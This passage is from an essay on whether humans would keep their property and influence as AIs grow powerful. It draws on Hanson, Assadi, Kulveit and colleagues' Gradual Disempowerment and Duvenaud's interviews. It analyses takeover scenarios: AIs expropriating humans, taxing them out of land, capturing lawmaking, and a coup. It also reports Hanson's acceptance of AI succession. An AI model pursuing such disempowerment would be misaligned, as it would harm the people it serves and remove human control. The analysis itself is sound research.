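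Those costs came from other tribes, though. White Americans didn't conclude that their own farms would be taken next. The same country kept millions of Black people enslaved for generations while white people's property stayed secure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same pattern from AIs. In America it lasted a long time without bringing down the economy.

Assadi thinks Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. He acknowledges that humans might one day lose a war with AIs and keep only part of their property. In a fast-growing economy, people could tolerate one such loss. A fund that had grown to $410 million would still hold $41 million after losing 90%. After three such losses it would hold only $410,000, so humans would need some assurance that AIs wouldn't take their property again.

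Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a profitable total expropriation. He attributes this to the huge gap in technology, the lack of a shared system of property, and the absence of any Tasmanian authorities the British could have negotiated with. The fighting lasted from the mid-1820s to 1832 and killed 600 to 900 Aboriginal Tasmanians and more than 200 colonists. In 1828 the colony's governor, George Arthur, ordered Aboriginal people out of the settled districts and let them return only for seasonal journeys, with a passport. The government later exiled survivors to Flinders Island, where about 130 of the roughly 180 exiles died. Assadi calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct", but their descendants still live in Tasmania.

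His claim that negotiation was impossible is doubtful. In 1832 Arthur called it "a fatal error" that the British had made no treaty when they first settled the island, and wrote that Aboriginal people well understood what a treaty was. Arthur may have wanted to please humanitarian superiors in London, but he had governed the colony throughout the worst of the war.

The point about a shared system of property holds up better. Britain authorised the first governor of New South Wales, which then included Tasmania, to grant land on the assumption that it already belonged to the King. Because the settlers' law had never recognised the earlier owners, settlers could hold secure titles among themselves without breaking it. Humans would be in a better position than those owners if AIs developed under human law and still depended on it when they became stronger. But AIs can't yet own anything under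 that law, so this part of Assadi's case describes a policy he hopes governments will adopt.

Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias argued about similar history in 2009, after he wrote that revolts by one part of society against another are rare. One counted about two new wars a year and estimated that governments could have killed some 250 million civilians in the twentieth century. That reader still sided with Hanson, because illness had killed far more people than violence, and took this as a sign that mass killing demands too much for anyone to do it for weak reasons. Another pointed out that humans only have to be exterminated once. Even a 0.1% chance of that each year adds up to about a 63% chance over a thousand years.

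Hanson is right if one counts every group that could in principle attack another, since hardly any do. But AIs and humans may be less like the short and tall people in his example than like settlers and the people whose land they wanted, where the weaker group held a great deal that the stronger could easily take. In such cases, the stronger group has often taken at least part of it.

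## Could humans lose their property without any law being broken?

Humans' wealth could pass to AIs without theft. Owners often lose property lawfully when they pay taxes or sell because costs have risen, and their share of wealth shrinks when they earn lower returns than other people. If AIs can own property, humans could end up with very little even if the law is always upheld.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave this worry its usual name in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes humans losing economic and political influence by small steps, without a sudden takeover. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines can fill these roles, organisations that keep humans on fall behind those that replace them, and there is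 less pressure to treat people well. This could happen even if no AI sought power and every AI did what its owner asked.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that humans stay rich, or get richer, while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks. Absolute disempowerment means that they can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Hanson already expects the human share to fall, so his forecast that human owners will live comfortably depends on relative disempowerment not becoming absolute.

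### How a share shrinks

Suppose humans own a small share of all wealth, and their wealth grows two percentage points a year more slowly than other owners' wealth. Their share then halves about every 35 years and falls to about a seventh of its original size after a century. The decline is slower while humans still own nearly everything. Starting from 99%, the same gap would take about 230 years to bring their share down to 50%.

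Such a gap can arise without any unfairness. If everyone earns the same return, but AIs reinvest all of it while humans spend 2% of their wealth each year on living, human wealth grows 2 percentage points more slowly per year. In the June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell argued that people who always want more capital will save more than people who eventually have enough, and will end up with most of the wealth. Patel thought the same selection would favour AIs, or firms run by AIs, that want to grow.

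Imas objected that rich people mostly want admiration and eventually spend their money, though he accepted the argument for anyone who wants wealth for its own sake. Trammell thinks such people already exist. He said they haven't taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. An AI that lasts indefinitely would not have to leave its wealth to heirs.

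What humans buy also matters. Patel pointed out that money paid to a human barista or dancer stays among humans, while money spent on machine-made goods goes to the machine economy, which doesn't need baristas. If humans own all the machines, that money returns to them as dividends, so it leaves human hands only if AIs own property themselves. This is a drawback of letting AIs own property, as Assadi proposes and as Salib and Goldstein also propose, because AIs with property can outsave humans.

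Owners can get richer while their share of total wealth falls, as with the fund in Hanson's em economy. If other owners' wealth grows 10% a year and human wealth grows 8%, humans are nearly 15 times richer after 35 years, although their share has roughly halved. This becomes a problem if the prices of things people need rise as fast as the whole economy grows. In this example, those prices would be 28 times higher after 35 years, so human wealth would buy only about half as much of what people need as before. Someone who began with ten times what they needed would run short after about 125 years.

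### Land, energy and taxes

Land and energy are most likely to become very expensive, because machines need them too. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, David Duvenaud described how this might happen. Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others. He expects a long and pleasant period first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments, and then danger once the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short. He imagines a few dozen people living on an acre that could support millions of simulated beings, whom the rest of society finds more sympathetic. Keeping the acre for humans might then look "criminally decadent".

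People who own their land don't have to pay rising rents, but a government can tax it. Duvenaud notes that people already defend property taxes for pushing older owners out of houses bigger than they need. By changing the law, a government could set the tax high enough to legally expropriate nearly all of the land's value. Suppose a plot earns $50,000 a year and sells for $1 million because investors want a 5% return. If the government then taxes it each year at 20% of its market value, a buyer needs it to earn 25% of its price to cover both the tax and the return, so the price falls to $200,000. The owner keeps the title but pays $40,000 of the $50,000 in tax and has lost 80% of the plot's value.

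AIs that could vote, or influence those who do, might tax land and savings until humans could no longer afford to live. The AIs would pay these taxes too, but they would also earn money from work, and humans would not. Family ties and the expectation of growing old help protect retirees today, but they may not restrain AIs.

AIs might still choose not to tax humans in this way, for fear that others would later do the same to them. That fear can make secure property an equilibrium, meaning that no party would gain by abandoning it alone, but only if nobody can be sure who will hold power later. The parties must also dislike risk, or gain a lot from investment, trade and specialisation, which insecure property would discourage.

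It is unclear whether AIs would meet these conditions. They might be able to predict who will be stronger, or be so alike that they gain little from specialising. Taxes are also harder to guard against than the robbery Assadi discusses, because they rise gradually and no particular rate marks the point at which property stops being secure. Patel worries that a 0.5% wealth tax would rise, as the American income tax did. He said that tax also started low, and marginal rates have since reached about 40%, or more than 50% in some states. Americans still invest and trade under those rates, which is reassuring about taxes in general but also suggests that AIs could tax humans quite heavily without losing confidence in their own property.

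Wiblin thought humans would by then have secured an agreement reserving part of the Earth for them, since AIs could expand into space. The AIs would give up very little, as the whole planet receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Duvenaud asked who would sign for the AIs. He compared humans to a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might decide to protect the forest, but if nobody is in charge, whoever lives next to the forest gains by clearing a bit more of it. He suspects good outcomes will last only with strong global coordination, but such coordination also frightens him because it could make a bad system permanent.

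But the monkey has no legal title to its land. Under Hanson's shared law, a neighbour who wanted a human's land would have to buy it, even without a world government. Humans would lose their land only if they sold it or the law changed, so they would need some influence over the law.

### When governments stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues think citizens' influence over their governments would fade. Governments now depend largely on taxes that citizens pay, so they have reason to keep citizens productive. They also rely on soldiers and police who can refuse orders, and on human officials and judges who use discretion in applying the law. AI could weaken all of these ties. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

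Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where people close to the ruling family hold comfortable posts but have little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democracy committed itself to sharing the oil money. Norway's example suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives make a large difference. But Norway still needs human workers and soldiers, so it doesn't show what happens when a government needs neither.

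Competition between countries could make matters worse. Duvenaud repeats an argument by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed better-educated soldiers. If military competition helped ordinary people gain schooling and rights, it might later take them away. Duvenaud also expects people who live on state payments to spend much of their time campaigning for larger ones, and governments to restrict protest in response. Wiblin doubted that foreign competition would be fierce enough to make people give up their rights if they were still wealthy and wanted to keep them.

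AIs might also come to write the laws. Politicians may ask them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means, until people can't follow the law without an AI's help. People would then depend on whoever controlled that AI. Duvenaud suspects that governments will keep fully obedient AIs for themselves and allow everyone else only restricted ones.

Even a law made to protect humans could fail because of how it defines "human". Duvenaud expects human-AI mixtures to claim to be human. If a law reserved 10% of all income for humans and these claims succeeded, ordinary people could receive less and less of that 10%. Trammell told Patel that he expects rules allowing only humans to be judges or legislators to be temporary, because political systems run by AIs will probably out-compete the others once they are much more efficient.

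*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. People who still had votes and most of the property might well interrupt that progress. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion, making resistance harder.

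### Why present owners might keep their lead

Some people have the opposite worry, that capital will matter more than ever once AI can do human work, and that today's owners will stay ahead permanently. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy now, because investors often can't recognise the best people, there are few of them, and many don't want to be hired. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and it had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. With AI, anyone who can pay for the computers can run copies of the best researcher, so a talented newcomer has little chance against someone who is already rich. Politics may not close the gap, since the largest falls in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

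This is a good reason to expect rich humans to stay ahead of poor ones, but a much weaker reason to expect them to stay ahead of AIs, which could buy the same labour and save more of the proceeds.

Owners can also fall behind by holding the wrong assets. Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. They still missed most of the new wealth, and he believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Patel says the Rockefellers might be trillionaires if their fortune had grown with the whole economy, but it was very hard to invest that broadly before index funds. He worries that it is becoming hard again, because much of the gain from AI may go to a few private companies while ordinary Americans mostly own houses.

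Trammell was less worried. He said private firms, leaving out tiny ones, account for well under 20% of the value of American companies, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. He also thought that if AI made capital very productive, even small savings would soon buy a lot.

People with no savings would need a share of someone else's wealth. Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks it would be dangerous for them to depend on a government cheque, because whoever held office would control their access to basic needs. He prefers giving everyone capital, though he admits it is hard to know which companies to put in people's portfolios. Trammell suggested a government could use a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, to buy shares for everyone.

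Shares are probably safer than a government cheque. A government can stop a payment without touching anyone else's property, but if it seizes some people's shares, other shareholders have reason to worry. But shareholders still depend on the government to enforce their claims.

### Losing comfort and losing control

Duvenaud also compares humans to kings, who once owned everything and had absolute power but became figureheads with a small part of the surplus. Humans might likewise own a huge machine economy on paper while understanding little of it and deciding nothing. The comparison illustrates the loss of power well, but it also suggests that humans could stay comfortable, since the British monarch has lost almost all power and is still very rich. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep some small rent forever. He thinks humans would be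 very vulnerable, and that the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment followed by something faster, such as a coup.

This makes his 70% to 80% estimate of the chance of "doom" by 2100 look surprisingly high. By doom he means that almost everything he values is gone, which needn't involve extinction. Unwilling people living on as poor digital copies would count. He also mostly counts futures in which AIs replace humanity and live interesting lives of their own. He said his estimate would be only 5% to 10% if he thought that kind of flourishing was good. So at least 60 percentage points of his estimate come from futures that someone with other values might welcome. In making the estimate, he also assumes that competition will probably win out over global coordination, and he calls his intuitions about that very weak.

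Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, a summary of a podcast episode, reports that Hanson wants people to think of AIs as their descendants. It adds that he worries less about AI taking over than about humanity losing its ability to evolve culturally. Every generation eventually loses control of the world to the next, and most parents accept this. If AIs are humanity's children in the relevant sense, losing control to them is no worse.

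Hanson doesn't expect these descendants to share present values. In a conversation with Katja Grace that the game designer Frank Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson says he is most confident that descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. When Grace worries about AIs that only want profit, he answers that people already want profit. But most people also want other things, and Grace was worried about AIs that don't.

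Duvenaud rejects a related argument, that people a thousand years ago would have been wrong to fix their values forever, so people now would be wrong to do it too. He calls this an optical illusion, because people measure moral progress by how close the past came to their own values, which makes history seem to improve right up to the present. By the same measure, it could get worse from here on. He also says that people who feel relaxed about other beings running the world in a thousand years should ask at what point their own descendants starve or get replaced.

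This argument about values doesn't settle whether human owners will stay comfortable. Hanson predicts they will because he expects AIs to need law and the economy to grow very fast. He finds losing control acceptable because of what he values, and people can accept either view without the other. Kulveit and colleagues think that humans who could no longer direct resources to their chosen ends would have lost something enormous, even if they lived as well as they do now. Someone who shares Hanson's affection for artificial descendants could still expect them to tax humans out of their homes. Human parents usually die within a few decades of handing over to their children, but humanity would need land and energy for as long as it survived.
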